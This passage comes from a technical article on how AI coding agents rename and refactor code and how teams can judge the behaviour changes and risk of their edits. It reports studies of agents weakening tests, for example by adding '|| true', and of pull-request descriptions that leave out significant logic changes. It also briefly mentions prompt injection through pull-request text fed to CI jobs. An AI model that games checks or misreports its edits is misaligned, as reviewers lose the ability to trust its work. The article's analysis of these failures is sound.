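The copying in step 3 has to wait because the older servers fill in only `surname`. If one of them saved a record after the copy, that record would have no family name. Until step 6, the team can also go back one version if something goes wrong.

With JSON records, a rename may cause problems without a failed query to alert anyone. For example, a new version of the program looks for `family_name` in an old record, doesn't find it and shows a blank. It is often better to rename only the field in the code and leave the stored name alone, since many database and JSON libraries let developers specify the stored name separately.

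### Editing text or calling a rename tool

An agent can search for the old name as text and edit each match, or it can call a language-aware tool that edits only the references to one declaration. Code editors usually do the latter through a language server, a program that analyses a project and can find where a function is used. Text search tends to return too many matches, because it includes comments, strings and unrelated things with the same name. A language server leaves those out, but it can also miss real uses in templates and configuration files.

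Xu (2026), in *Does a Language Server Save Tokens for Coding Agents?*, compared text search with a language server on small sets of tasks. Claude Opus 4.8, a model from Anthropic, had to list every call to each of five functions in the Python library requests. With text search, 76% of the places it listed were real calls, compared with 100% with a language server. With either tool, it found only about two-thirds of the calls. Text search was far less precise for names that recur in comments and strings. For `parseAccept`, a function in a TypeScript web framework, only 7% of the listed places were right.

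Text search did better when agents had to carry out renames. Xu chose six helper functions in requests, each used in two to six files. With text search, every attempt passed. With a language server that returned only the location of each reference, 67% passed, and with one that also returned the surrounding lines, 83% passed. (In the abstract, Xu gives the failure rate with locations only as three-quarters, which conflicts with the one-third in the results.)

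In this experiment, the language server only found the references and the agent still edited the text, so it didn't test a rename tool. The grading also favoured text search, because an attempt could fail if the old name remained in a comment. Both language-server setups failed one task for that reason. A stale comment misleads readers, but it doesn't normally change what the program does. With six tasks and two or three attempts at most, a single comment had a large effect on the result.

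A more serious problem is that a language server can return an incomplete list of references without warning. Pyright, a language server for Python, returned only the function's definition until Xu opened all the source files, and then returned 14 references. An agent that trusted the first list would rename the definition and break every caller. Another Python server found 5 of 15 references to a function, while pyright found 14.

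*Propagating Developer Intent through Agentic Coordinated Refactoring* (Bellur, Ullah and colleagues, 2026) studies renames that call for other renames. In Apache Flink, a data-processing system, a developer replaced "join hint" with "query hint" in 24 names, which affected 39 files. Given the same task, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code renamed 6 of the 24 and changed 4 of the files. The researchers then gave it rename tools for ten similar tasks from Flink, but better editing tools evidently didn't help it choose the right names. On average, it made 27% of the developers' renames, and only 21% of the renames it made matched theirs.

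An agent can also rename far too much. In one test, the open-source agent OpenCode ran a script that replaced `doc` with `document` across a project, making more than 3,700 unnecessary renames. Direct editing caused errors that a rename tool should prevent. When GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller OpenAI model, edited code directly, 45% to 92% of the files it modified failed to compile, depending on the project.

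Bellur and colleagues therefore built a system in which a model proposes renames, a developer accepts or rejects them, and the rename command in the IntelliJ editor makes the edits. The command first checks, among other things, that the new name won't hide a variable or change which method a call reaches. The system updates comments separately by find-and-replace, because the command doesn't change them. Bellur and colleagues report no compilation errors or changes in behaviour from the system's edits.

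Only 45% of the system's proposals on one benchmark and 51.5% on another matched the renames that developers had made. Even a correct rename can be unwanted. The Flink developer left the public method `getAllJoinHints` unchanged, but in the researchers' walkthrough, the system proposes renaming it until a developer objects in order to protect existing callers. IntelliJ's checks can't detect affected callers if they are in other repositories.

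Several agents now have tools of this kind. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes an agent with two language-server tools for finding symbols and four for editing them. In February, Microsoft (2026) announced a tool that lets Copilot's agent in Visual Studio list every reference to a symbol. Visual Studio Code gained a rename tool for agents in March.

An agent that has a rename tool may not use it. According to Visual Studio Code's *February 2026 (version 1.110)* (2026), agents strongly prefer text search even though it works less well for renaming, and developers can encourage them to use the rename tool by naming it in their instructions. Xu found that the choice depends on the task. Claude models that had both text search and a language server used the language server at most 6% of the time when looking for the file to fix, but 45% to 57% of the time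 when listing a function's callers. These small experiments tested finding code, so they don't show how often agents call a rename command in everyday use.

The two methods miss different things, so it makes sense to have an agent use both. It can call the rename tool first, then search for the old name as text and decide separately about each remaining match. The search will find the old name in comments, templates and configuration files that the tool didn't change, but neither method will find `export_csv` if the program assembles that name at run time.

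## Refactorings by AI agents, and changes that mix several kinds

A rename is one of the simplest refactorings, and a tool can check most of the conditions that make it safe. Other refactorings rearrange code, such as by splitting a long function in two or moving a method to another class. These are harder to check, and agents often make them during other work.

### Refactoring as a claim

A pull request titled "Refactor the tokenizer" can change the program's behaviour, even though the title implies that it doesn't. This happened with `getTokenList` and, according to the developer's labels, with 64 of the 217 refactorings that Rope performed.

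The word "refactoring" is confusing because people also use it for any edit of a certain shape. RefactoringMiner, a program that many researchers use to find refactorings in Java projects, compares the syntax trees before and after a commit. It recognizes about a hundred patterns, such as a block of code that has become a separate method, but it doesn't check whether the program still works. For *Refactoring Runaway*, Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran it on patches by AI agents. It counted a total of 1,122 refactorings in two patches in which the agent had rolled a whole project back to an older version, and the researchers had to discard both.

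William Opdyke's 1992 doctoral dissertation gave each refactoring preconditions, which the program must meet beforehand for the edit to preserve behaviour. Before deleting a method, for instance, a tool must check that nothing calls it. Martin Fowler's book *Refactoring* (1999) brought refactoring to working programmers with a catalogue of named edits and advice to take small steps and run the tests after each one.

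The second edition of the catalogue has 61 refactorings. One of them, Extract Variable, gives a name to an expression by storing its value in a variable. Its first step is a precondition in plain words, to make sure that the expression has no side effects, meaning that it does nothing except produce a value. If a program calls `next_ticket()` twice to get two ticket numbers, and an agent stores the result of one call and uses it in both places, two customers get the same number.

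Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Test-Driven Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models* that a refactoring also needs a structural aim, such as removing duplication. Comparing the behaviour of the old and new programs can't show whether the new structure is better, so a reviewer may reasonably reject a refactoring that preserves behaviour.

### The old program as a reference

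Behaviour is easier to check for a refactoring than for a logic change. The argument goes like this:

1. A refactoring is meant to do exactly what the old program did.
2. The old program still exists, so anyone can run it on an input to find out what the new one should produce.
3. Any difference that a relevant observer can see therefore disproves the claim, and nobody has to decide which result is better.
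4. A logic change is meant to produce different results for some inputs.
5. For those inputs, the old program produces the result that the author wants to replace, so it can't show what the new result should be.
6. Someone must therefore judge whether the difference is the wanted one.

Suppose a shop charges for delivery unless an order is over £50, and a developer asks an agent to make delivery free at exactly £50 too. The agent should change `total > 50` to `total >= 50`. If it writes `total >= 5` by mistake, comparing the old and new programs will show that they treat a £20 order differently. But comparing them after the correct edit would also show a difference, at £50. Only someone who knows what the shop wants can tell which difference is right.

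The old program can still help to check a logic change if the author states the set of inputs, D, for which the result should change. For any input i outside D, the two programs should give the same result, o(P, i) = o(P′, i), as in a refactoring. In the example, D contains only £50, so the difference at £20 is a mistake. But a tool can't work out D from the two programs, and most people don't describe a task this exactly.

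A logic change can have a reference too, if the team writes a specification or a test for the new behaviour in advance. Such tests are very useful, but to write them, someone has to decide what the program should do. If the agent writes both the code and the test, both can contain the same misunderstanding.

The old program is also harder to use as a reference than the argument implies. A refactoring may change a method's parameters, so the same call no longer works in both versions. Results may also differ between runs because of the clock or the network.

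#### A bug fix described as a refactoring

Say an agent simplifies the code that decides whether a day falls within a sale:

```diff
-    if day >= start:
-        if day < end:
-            return True
-    return False
+    return start <= day <= end
```

The old code excludes the last day and the new code includes it. If the shop always meant to include the last day, the agent has fixed a bug, but the change still isn't a refactoring. Someone who doesn't know the shop's policy can confirm this by running both versions on the last day. The pull request should be relabelled as a logic change so that someone who does know the policy can decide whether to approve it.

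#### A refactoring that removes a bug other code relied on

Suppose a function works out how many pages a list needs, and an agent replaces the calculation with a standard one:

```diff
-    return items // size + 1          # divide, round down, add one
+    return math.ceil(items / size)    # divide, round up
```

With 25 items and ten per page, both versions return 3. With 20 items, the old version wrongly returns 3 and the new one returns 2. Anyone who looks only at this function will think the edit is an improvement.

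But suppose a developer noticed the mistake years ago and worked around it by making the export code subtract one from the page count whenever the items exactly fill the last page. After the agent's edit, the export code still subtracts one, now from 2, and leaves out the last ten items.

A test based on the function's documentation would pass, because the new result matches the documentation. Comparing the function's old and new results, or the old and new exported files, would reveal the problem. A team should therefore check a refactoring against what the old program did, even where that behaviour was wrong.

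### What agents refactor

In *Agentic Refactoring*, Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2026) report the broadest study of the refactorings that agents make. From AIDev, a public dataset of 932,791 pull requests by five coding agents, they selected commits that changed Java files in open-source projects. After they removed coursework, tutorials and similar projects, 14,998 commits from 1,613 projects remained. RefactoringMiner found 51,412 refactorings in these commits.

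The researchers classed 26.1% of the commits as explicitly aimed at refactoring. A commit counted if RefactoringMiner found a refactoring in it and its message matched one of 87 patterns. Some patterns are very broad, such as any word that starts with "add", "fix" or "creat". A commit called "Add export button" would count if the agent also renamed a variable, so 26.1% is probably too high. When an AI model sorted these commits by purpose, it labelled 11.4% of them as bug fixes.

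The other 36.6% of the refactorings were in commits whose messages matched none of the patterns. Only 1,882 of those commits contained any refactoring, an average of about ten refactorings each, compared with about eight in the commits whose messages mentioned refactoring. This doesn't fit well with Horikawa and colleagues' suggestion that refactorings without a matching message tend to appear sporadically during other work. A few huge commits could have raised the average, but the lack of any mention of refactoring in a message is clearly no sign that the commit contains little of it.

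Agents and people refactor in similar ways. Of the agents' refactorings, 52.4% changed only the signature of a class, method or field (its name, parameters or access, for example), compared with 54.9% for people. Other code can depend on a signature, so these edits need the same checks on callers as a rename. The agents' most common single refactoring was renaming a variable, at 7.6% of the total, compared with 3.3% in an earlier study of human developers. Changing a variable's type came next. Both affect only the inside of a method.

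The measured benefits were small. Refactorings that changed both a signature and the code behind it shortened the affected class by a median of about 15 lines. The median change in the number of "smells" (patterns that suggest poor design) was zero. Readers may still find the code clearer, since these measures don't capture better names.

OpenAI's Codex made 89.3% of the commits and Anthropic's Claude Code only 0.6%, so the results mostly describe Codex's work on open-source Java projects. People may also have edited the agents' code before committing it. Most importantly for sorting edits, the researchers counted refactorings without testing whether they preserved behaviour. The projects merged 86.9% of the pull requests, but a merge doesn't show that an edit preserved behaviour, since maintainers also merged the `getTokenList` edit.

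### How often model-made refactorings change behaviour

*Refactoring with LLMs* (Chen Kuang Piao, Paul and colleagues, 2025) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3 on real code and on textbook examples from Fowler's catalogue. Newer models have superseded both. Two researchers judged the textbook results by eye. When the prompt included Fowler's step-by-step instructions, DeepSeek-V3 succeeded on all 61 refactorings and GPT-4o-mini on 84%.

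The results on real code were much worse. The researchers took 53 refactorings from the history of two Java projects, asked the models to redo them, inserted the answers into the projects, compiled them and ran the tests. Only 38% to 51% of the answers compiled, depending on the model and the instructions. Those that compiled caused few new test failures, and DeepSeek-V3's caused none with four of the five kinds of instruction.

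Some of the compilation failures come from the set-up. The models received a piece of code and returned a new version, and a program replaced only that piece. If a model changed a method's parameters, the callers elsewhere stayed as they were. An agent can read the compiler's error and update the callers, so its code should compile more often. Code that doesn't compile is also fairly harmless, because the automated checks stop it before it merges.

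A refactoring that compiles, runs and gives a different answer is more dangerous. For example:

```diff
-    if discount is None:
-        discount = 10
+    discount = discount or 10
```

Both versions use a discount of 10 when the caller gives none, and both keep a discount of 5. But Python treats zero as false, so a customer whose discount is 0 now gets 10. Tests that try only a missing discount and a discount of 5 will pass.

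Dristi and Dwyer (2026), in *A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings*, looked for failures of this kind by comparing refactored programs with the originals. They asked six models to simplify or speed up 364 small Python programs, and told them to return the code unchanged if they couldn't edit it safely. A fuzzer, which generates inputs automatically, then produced 1,000 or 2,000 valid inputs for each program. The researchers counted a refactoring as not equivalent if the old and new versions gave different outputs for even one input.

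Excluding code that timed out or failed to compile left 3,538 refactorings. The share that changed behaviour was 19% for GPT-4o, 22% for both Olmo-3 and Qwen-2.5-Coder, 26% for CodeLlama, 34% for StarChat2 and 35% for Codestral. Simplifying code was about as risky as speeding it up, although simplifying usually involves less rewriting.

Of the 933 refactorings that changed behaviour, 202 (22%) passed all the tests that came with the programs. These 202 made up about 6% of all the refactorings compared. Having more tests didn't help much. The tests missed roughly the same share of faulty refactorings in a collection with about 21 tests per program as in one with 3.

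These rates don't describe today's agents. GPT-4o is several generations behind OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and the other five are open models with 13 to 32 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The models also answered in one go, without running anything, whereas an agent can run tests and try again. On the other hand, the programs were short exercises with no outside callers, stored data or configuration to break. The finding about tests should hold for longer than the failure rates, because it depends mostly on which inputs the tests cover, and an agent that reruns the same tests will miss the same inputs.

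### Why mixed changes are hard to check

A mixed change, which researchers call a tangled change, is a pull request or commit that contains several kinds of edits. Mixing makes the old program much less useful as a reference for checking the new one. If a pull request fixes a bug and restructures the code around it, the two versions are supposed to behave differently somewhere, so a difference in behaviour no longer shows that the restructuring introduced an error.

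A team can get the reference back by separating the refactoring from the fix. Let R be the program after the refactoring but before the fix. A tool or a reviewer can check that R behaves like P, and a reviewer can then judge the change from R to P′, which contains only the fix.

Tian and colleagues found that human developers mix refactoring with other changes more often than agents do. They examined 3,691 patches that three agent programs, each running 12 models, produced for 128 issues in Java projects. The issues were requests for bug fixes, features or improvements to features, and none was mainly a request for refactoring. RefactoringMiner detected refactorings in 21% of the agents' patches and in 37% of the patches that developers wrote for the same issues. The developers also made more refactorings per patch, 1.75 compared with 0.66.

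Some of this restructuring is necessary, since a fix may need a new parameter or a method that two callers can share. Tian and colleagues suggest that models learned to do the rest from public repositories, where people often tidy up code while fixing something else. This is plausible, but the study doesn't test it. The agent program that runs the model also seems to matter. With the same 12 models, 15% of patches from OpenHands contained refactorings, compared with 26% from SWE-agent.

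Patches with refactorings had 58% lower odds of compiling, after adjusting for patch size, task difficulty, the model and other factors. Refactorings had no clear link to whether the patch resolved the issue. One task for a Java library called for a second version of an existing method, with an extra parameter. The successful patches added this version, but one agent added the parameter to the existing method instead. RefactoringMiner classifies this edit as an Add Parameter refactoring. The library required the original method, so the code no longer compiled.

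Newer models have since overtaken all 12, which include Claude 3.7 Sonnet, OpenAI's o1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the rates may have changed. Misunderstanding may partly explain the link with compilation, because a model that has misunderstood the code is likely both to restructure it and to break it.

### Edits that nobody asked for

Some agents go far beyond the task. Tian and colleagues describe a pull request in which an agent changed 16,881 lines in 89 files when the issue was to remove three lines of unused code. In another project, an agent that was asked to lengthen a timeout in an unreliable test added so much defensive code that a developer told it to "limit the changes to absolute minimum".

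In *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026) examined patches by 18 recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, all running in GitHub's Copilot command-line agent, to find out how common unneeded edits are. Their main sample was 6,728 patches that had solved tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 Python tasks from real projects. They divided each patch into blocks of neighbouring changed lines, removed one block at a time and reran the task's tests. If the tests still passed, they counted the block as unneeded.

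On average, 11% of the code blocks in an agent's patch were unneeded, compared with about 14% in human developers' patches for the same tasks. The typical model changed 2.3 times as many lines as the developer, but most of the extra edits were tests and documentation. On a second set of longer tasks, about a fifth of the code blocks were unneeded in both agents' and developers' patches.

When sorting edits, the effect of the unneeded blocks matters more than their number. Goel and colleagues had an AI model write calls to the changed code, then ran these calls with and without each unneeded block. In 89% of cases the behaviour differed. For example, a block might raise an exception that the old code didn't, or suppress one that it did. Most of the unneeded code was therefore a small logic change and very little of it was tidying, so it is a mistake for reviewers to skim past it as harmless.

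"Unneeded" means only that the tests passed without the block. Some of these blocks do useful work that the tests don't cover, which is presumably why developers' patches contain them too. The researchers therefore tried a stricter measure that also counts a block as needed if its effect on behaviour matches the developer's patch. On this measure, agents leave 4.5 percentage points more unneeded code than developers, whereas with tests alone they leave 2.3 points less. The stricter measure favours developers because it uses their patches as the standard, so it is unclear which group over-edits more.

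The agent wrote 83% of the unneeded code in steps where it was writing the fix, and only 4% in steps where it was exploring or debugging. Removing leftover debugging code at the end would therefore leave most of the unneeded code in place.

Removing unneeded code afterwards works only partly. When Goel and colleagues asked agents to audit their own diffs, the agents found 36% of the unneeded code, and about a third of what they flagged was needed. A program that removed every block the visible tests passed without caught 67%, but more than half of what it removed was needed, and 11% of the trimmed patches no longer solved the task. Telling the agent to make minimal changes may not help much either, since the researchers cite earlier work in which such instructions barely reduced the size of patches to whole repositories.

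### Descriptions that don't match the diff

Mixed changes would be easier to review if the description listed everything in them. Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, checked how well descriptions matched the changes in 23,247 pull requests from AIDev. They scored each one on whether the description's length suited the size of the change, whether the kinds of file it mentioned had changed, and whether its wording suited the type of task.

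By this measure, 1.7% of the pull requests had a description that clearly didn't match the code. The rate was 3.5% for refactorings. Across agents, it ranged from 0.4% for Devin to 8.7% for GitHub Copilot. The true rates could be quite different. In a sample of 600 hand-labelled pull requests, the score flagged only 55% of the mismatches, and 26% of the pull requests it flagged were false alarms.

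The researchers also sorted 432 partly or wholly mismatched pull requests by type. In 45% of them, the description claimed changes that weren't in the code. This kind of mismatch wastes a reviewer's time but is unlikely to let a dangerous edit through. Many of these pull requests may have been unfinished, since the researchers advise reviewers to check that the diff isn't empty and to look for phrases such as "I'm starting to work on it". Maintainers accepted 3% of Copilot's mismatched pull requests, compared with 59% of its others.

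The description left out significant changes in 22% of the mismatched pull requests. For refactorings the figure was 41%, which made this the most common fault. This fault matters most for automatic approval, because a team that trusts the word "refactoring" in a title may merge a logic change that the description doesn't mention.

The score that Gong and colleagues used would miss many such cases. If an agent describes a change to three source files as a refactoring, but one edit turns `>` into `>=`, the length, file types and wording can all look right. Someone has to compare what the two versions of the program do to find that edit.

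## Why preserving behaviour and being low-risk are different things

Comparing the old and new programs can show whether an edit changes behaviour, but not how much harm a mistake would do. Correcting a spelling error on a help page changes what users see but is very unlikely to hurt anyone. Tidying the login code is meant to leave its behaviour unchanged, but a mistake could lock out every customer.

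### Risk as expected harm

The risk of an edit is the harm a team should expect from it on average. A simple estimate multiplies three numbers:

risk = p × m × c

Here p is the chance that the edit does something unwanted, m is the chance that the checks (tests, tools and any human review) miss it, and c is the amount of harm it does before someone undoes it. A change in behaviour that the team wants doesn't count towards p. If an edit could go wrong in several ways, the team adds up the risks.

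The numbers in this table are invented, for an online shop:

| Edit | p | m | c | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New wording on a help page | 2% | 90% | £50 | £0.90 |
| Variable rename in one function | 0.5% | 20% | £2,000 | £2 |
| New discount rule | 15% | 30% | £10,000 | £450 |
| Refactoring of the login code | 5% | 20% | £200,000 | £2,000 |

The discount rule is three times as likely to go wrong as the login refactoring, but it carries less than a quarter of the risk. If better tests missed only 1% of faults in the login code, the refactoring's risk would fall to £100, below that of the discount rule. Checks almost never catch a mistake on the help page, but this hardly matters because the mistake costs so little.

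Nobody knows these numbers precisely, but rough guesses are often enough. Doubling or halving any one of them would still leave the rename less risky than the discount rule. However, the average doesn't show how bad the worst case is. The £2,000 for the login code represents a 1% chance of losing £200,000, which could ruin a small company. Small risks also add up, since an agent can quickly produce a thousand renames, which together carry as much risk as one login refactoring.

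In practice, m may be larger than passing tests suggest. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) covers 4,882 pull requests by coding agents. The projects' existing tests ran 61.5% of the changed lines in Java and only 27.0% in Python. In 64.8% of the Python pull requests, they ran none of the changed lines. A test can rarely find a fault in a line it doesn't run, and even when it runs the line, it can miss the fault if it doesn't check the result.

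### Where behaviour and risk come apart

Many edits both preserve behaviour and are low-risk. If an agent renames `n` to `row_count` inside a ten-line function that prints a weekly report, a tool can check every reference, and a mistake would spoil one report. But the formula leaves out the extra work that even correct edits create for other people. According to *On the Influence of Refactoring Types on Merge Effort* (2026), merges with one to nine renamed fields were 1.6 times as likely as the average merge to need extra work, and merges with 100 or more were five times as likely. Branch size probably explains part of that difference.

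Other edits are meant to preserve behaviour but are high-risk. Suppose a shop's program asks a payment company to charge a card, and asks again if no answer arrives. It sends a key with each request so that the payment company can recognize a repeat and charge the customer only once. An agent restructures the code:

```diff
-key = new_key()
 for attempt in range(3):
+    key = new_key()
     if charge(card, total, key):
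         break
```

The agent has moved a line closer to where the program uses it, which is a common way to tidy code. Both versions do the same thing unless the payment company's answer to the first request gets lost. In that case, the new version repeats the request with a new key, and the customer pays twice. A test with a simulated payment company that always answers will still pass.

An edit can also change behaviour and be low-risk. If an agent changes a button from "Sign in" to "Log in", every user can see the difference, but nobody loses anything. Changes to wording about prices or consent can be riskier. A new feature can also be low-risk if it is behind a feature flag, a setting that turns part of a program on or off. While the flag is off, the new code doesn't run, so a fault in it does no harm. The risk returns when someone turns the flag on, which may take only a one-word edit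 to a settings file. *SRE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark for agents that keep online services running, includes faults of this kind in its catalogue.

Finally, some edits change behaviour and are high-risk. Suppose a shop's program deletes customer accounts after two years without a login, and a developer asks an agent to shorten this to one year. If the agent counts from the day the customer opened the account instead of the last login, the program will delete the accounts of long-standing customers who still log in.

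A team therefore needs to ask whether an edit changes behaviour and what happens if the team is wrong. The first answer determines whether the team can use the old program as a reference or needs someone to judge the new result. The second determines how strong the evidence has to be. A tool's verdict is enough for `row_count`. For the payment code, the team would also want a test in which an answer gets lost, and a reviewer who knows how payments fail.

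*When LLM-Generated Refactorings Ripple* (2026) records whether a refactoring passes its tests separately from whether a screen marks it as high-risk to callers and dependencies. Of 60 model-made refactorings that passed their tests, the screen marked 50 as high-risk. Overall, it marked 810 of the 864 refactorings with usable data, and still marked 714 after the researchers raised its threshold from 5 to 20, which is too many to help a team decide where to look. The researchers didn't have enough independently checked cases to estimate how many of these alarms were justified, so the 50 refactorings were not necessarily dangerous.

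### Edits that contain no product logic

Some edits leave the product's own code alone but still affect what happens, either at once or through later edits. The clearest case is a test:

```diff
-assert price_after_discount(100) == 90
+assert price_after_discount(100) > 0
```

The shop works exactly as before, but the test now accepts almost any price, so a later edit that breaks the discount is more likely to get through. In the formula, a weaker test raises m, the chance that the checks miss a fault, for every later edit to the code it covers. Suppose an agent weakens the login tests and m rises from 20% to 40%. The login refactoring in the table would then carry a risk of £4,000 instead of £2,000. Although the edit that weakened the tests broke nothing, it would add £20,000 of expected harm if the team made ten edits like that refactoring.

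GitHub's *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here's how to review them* warns that some agents get failing checks to pass by removing tests or adding `|| true` to a test command, which makes the command count as successful even when the tests fail. The guide advises reviewers to block any change that weakens the checks unless the author can justify it. It doesn't give a figure for how often agents weaken checks in these ways.

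*Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, 2026) offers some reassurance about how agents treat existing tests. It compared 18,375 merged pull requests that involved an agent with 95,759 that showed no trace of one, in 391 Java repositories. Within the same repository and for changes of similar size, pull requests involving an agent had 23% to 49% lower odds of deleting tests and 24% to 30% lower odds of modifying them. But the study included only merged pull requests, so reviewers may already have rejected the worst cases.

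Leaving tests alone isn't always good either, because a test can become weaker when the code around it changes. Milanese and colleagues cite a benchmark by Shang and colleagues in which agents repaired failing tests but did worst on tests that still passed even though they no longer checked the updated behaviour, because the agents were reacting to failures.

#### Build and deployment configuration

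Configuration files determine how a team builds its program, where the program runs and which other services it contacts. A mistake in them can affect a whole service at once. *Cloud Uptime Archive* (2025) includes failure reports from Microsoft's Azure and Google Cloud. Configuration errors caused most of the outages that the providers explained, but the providers gave no cause for about 46%. *Characterizing Post-Incident Software Evolution* (2026) reports that at Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, changes made after an incident were 4.6 times more likely than other changes to target server configuration. This suggests that configuration plays a large part in incidents, but engineers may also change it to prevent another incident even when it didn't cause the last one.

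A wrong setting may not produce an error. *Rethinking Software Misconfigurations in the Real World* (2024) covers 772 cases. In 259 of them, someone had misunderstood what a setting meant, and 112 of those failed without an error message. For example, someone may set a timeout to 30, meaning seconds, when the program counts in milliseconds.

Maintainers accept agents' edits to build and continuous integration (CI) files fairly readily. In *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026), they merged 74% of agents' pull requests for builds and 79% of those for CI, compared with 84% for documentation and 64% for bug fixes. Many of the build and CI edits may well be simple and correct, but a mistake in a build file can do far more damage than one in a help page.

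#### Dependency versions

A dependency is a piece of outside software that a program uses. Upgrading one can take a single line:

```diff
-commons-text 1.9
+commons-text 1.10.0
```

This edit causes the failure described earlier in a program that adds words to the list from `getTokenList`, even though the program's own code hasn't changed. *Update from Hell* (2026) collects 203 real upgrades in which developers had to repair their source code as well as change the version number. New versions can change interfaces, types and build requirements, and a project's existing tests may not detect these changes.

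When agents choose dependency versions themselves, they select one with a known security weakness in 2.5% of cases, compared with 1.6% for people, according to *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (2026). The agents' vulnerable choices were also harder to repair, because 36.8% needed a major upgrade, compared with 12.9% of people's, and major upgrades are more likely to break existing code. Refusing all upgrades would also be unsafe, because a program that stays on an old version keeps that version's weaknesses.

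#### Permissions and instruction files

Changing one word in a GitHub workflow file, from `contents: read` to `contents: write`, lets an automated job change the repository. Nothing happens straight away, but a later mistake or attack can do more damage, so c rises. GitHub warns about jobs that copy text from a pull request into an AI model's prompt and then run the model's answer as a command. If such a job has write access, a stranger could change the code by writing a pull request description that manipulates the model.

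Coding agents read instruction files, with names such as `AGENTS.md` and `CLAUDE.md`, before they start work. These files look like documentation, but *Agent READMEs* (2025), a study of 2,303 of them, found that developers keep revising them, much as they do configuration. In the experiments in *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026), agents ran more tests and used more of a project's own tools when such a file was present. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) found that real instruction files could change what agents did but never turned a nearly successful attempt into a success.

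It is unclear how much these files help, but editing them does affect agents' work. If someone deletes the line "run all the tests before you open a pull request", p and m may both rise for every later edit by an agent. A rule that treats all `.md` files as documentation would let that deletion through.

### What a revert cannot undo

It helps to split the cost of a fault into two parts:

c = h × t + k

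Here h is the harm per hour, t is the number of hours until someone undoes the edit, and k is the harm that remains afterwards. Suppose a faulty discount rule loses the shop £500 an hour, and the team reverts it after 20 hours. The loss is the £10,000 in the table, and k is zero. Reverting an edit sooner reduces t but not k. If the team could notice and revert the faulty rule within an hour, the cost would be £500 and the risk would fall from £450 to £22.50.

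If the account-deletion edit goes wrong, for example, reverting it stops further deletions but doesn't bring any account back. The team may have a backup, but restoring it can lose whatever customers did since. Messages are worse, because nobody can unsend 40,000 emails with the wrong price. And once other developers' programs call a newly published method, reverting the edit that added it is itself a behaviour-changing edit.

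A refactoring can also leave lasting damage. *When does a Refactoring Induce Bugs?* (Bavota, De Carluccio and colleagues, 2012) describes one in ArgoUML, a program for drawing software diagrams. Developers moved the code for shadows into a new class. Users could still draw shadows, but the shadows were gone when they reopened a saved diagram. Correcting the code would let users save shadows again, but they would presumably have to redraw the ones they had lost.

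Faults can also take a long time to surface. *Assessing the Bug-Proneness of Refactored Code* (Ferreira, Arkoh and colleagues, 2025) describes a commit to Spring Boot, a framework for Java applications. A developer moved some lines into a new method without passing on the arguments that users type when they start the program. Almost four months later, a user who had upgraded reported that the program no longer loaded a configuration file. By then, other code may depend on the faulty edit, and reverting the edit could break that code too.

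Reverting is still useful for many faults. According to *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025), engineers dealt with 8.9% of incidents by going back to an earlier version of the software and with 6.3% by undoing a configuration change. These percentages are of all incidents, including many that weren't caused by a recent edit, so they don't show how often reverting works when an edit caused the incident.

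### Which changes lead to bugs

Researchers have tried to measure how often different kinds of edit cause bugs, mostly with a method called SZZ. It starts from a bug fix, finds the earlier commit that last changed the lines the fix changed, and treats that commit as the cause of the bug.

Bavota and colleagues applied SZZ to 12,922 refactorings in 63 releases of three Java programs. Of the refactored classes, 15% had a change that later needed a bug fix, but in most releases they were no more likely than other classes to have such a change. The share was 40% each for Pull Up Method and Extract Subclass, two refactorings that move code between a general class and its more specific subclasses. These figures come from only 15 and 10 classes, so they are very uncertain. They also attributed a bug to a refactoring if the faulty change affected the same class between the same two releases, even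 if it was in a different commit.

Di Penta, Bavota and Zampetti (2020), in *On the Relationship between Refactoring Actions and Bugs*, repeated the work on 103 Java projects and matched individual commits and lines. In the median Apache project, commits with refactorings had 2.13 times the odds of leading to a bug fix in the same file, but only 1.13 times the odds when the fix had to change a refactored line. The odds varied a lot by kind. In this table, a number above 1 means that a bug fix was more likely than for commits without that kind of refactoring:

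| Refactoring | Odds of a later bug fix |
|---|---|
| Extract Subclass | 2.07 |
| Move and Rename Method | 1.51 |
| Pull Up Method | 1.03 |
| Extract Method | 0.86 |
| Rename Variable | 0.65 |
| Rename Method | 0.54 |
| Rename Class | 0.46 |

The larger study supports the earlier warning about Extract Subclass but not the one about Pull Up Method. Di Penta and colleagues also checked 384 of the blamed refactorings by hand and found that only 38% had helped cause the bug. In the other cases, the bug was often older than the refactoring or in another part of a mixed commit. *The Impact of Refactoring Changes on the SZZ Algorithm* (Campos Neto, da Costa and Kulesza, 2018) also warns that SZZ can wrongly blame refactorings.

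Other studies conflict with these results. Ferreira and colleagues examined 27,450 refactorings in 12 Java projects and concluded that refactored code was less likely to become buggy than other code. They found no bugs linked to Pull Up Method, but they looked only at code that already had design problems, so their comparison is different. Kim, Cai and Kim (2011) studied three projects and found that after refactorings of programming interfaces, there were more bug fixes but developers fixed bugs faster. The kind of refactoring seems to matter more than whether an edit counts as a refactoring.

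#### Renames and formatting

These studies separate renames from other refactorings, and the results for renames look mostly encouraging. Di Penta and colleagues call them "largely harmless", and Ferreira and colleagues linked 7% of the bugs they found to Rename Method and none to Rename Class. For Bavota and colleagues, however, their rate for Rename Method was 15%, the same as for refactorings overall.

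SZZ probably undercounts bugs from renames. When a rename misses a reference, the later fix changes a line that the rename never touched, so SZZ attributes the bug to an older commit. The results are therefore better evidence about the lines a rename changes than about the lines it misses.

None of these studies gives a defect rate for formatting edits. Di Penta and colleagues set their tool to ignore non-Java files and changes to whitespace and comments. This makes sense when looking for the origin of a bug, but the tool could never identify a formatting edit as the cause. The Java-only filter also excludes most configuration files, dependency lists and instruction files. The case for treating formatting as low-risk therefore rests on how parsers handle layout.

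#### Size and spread

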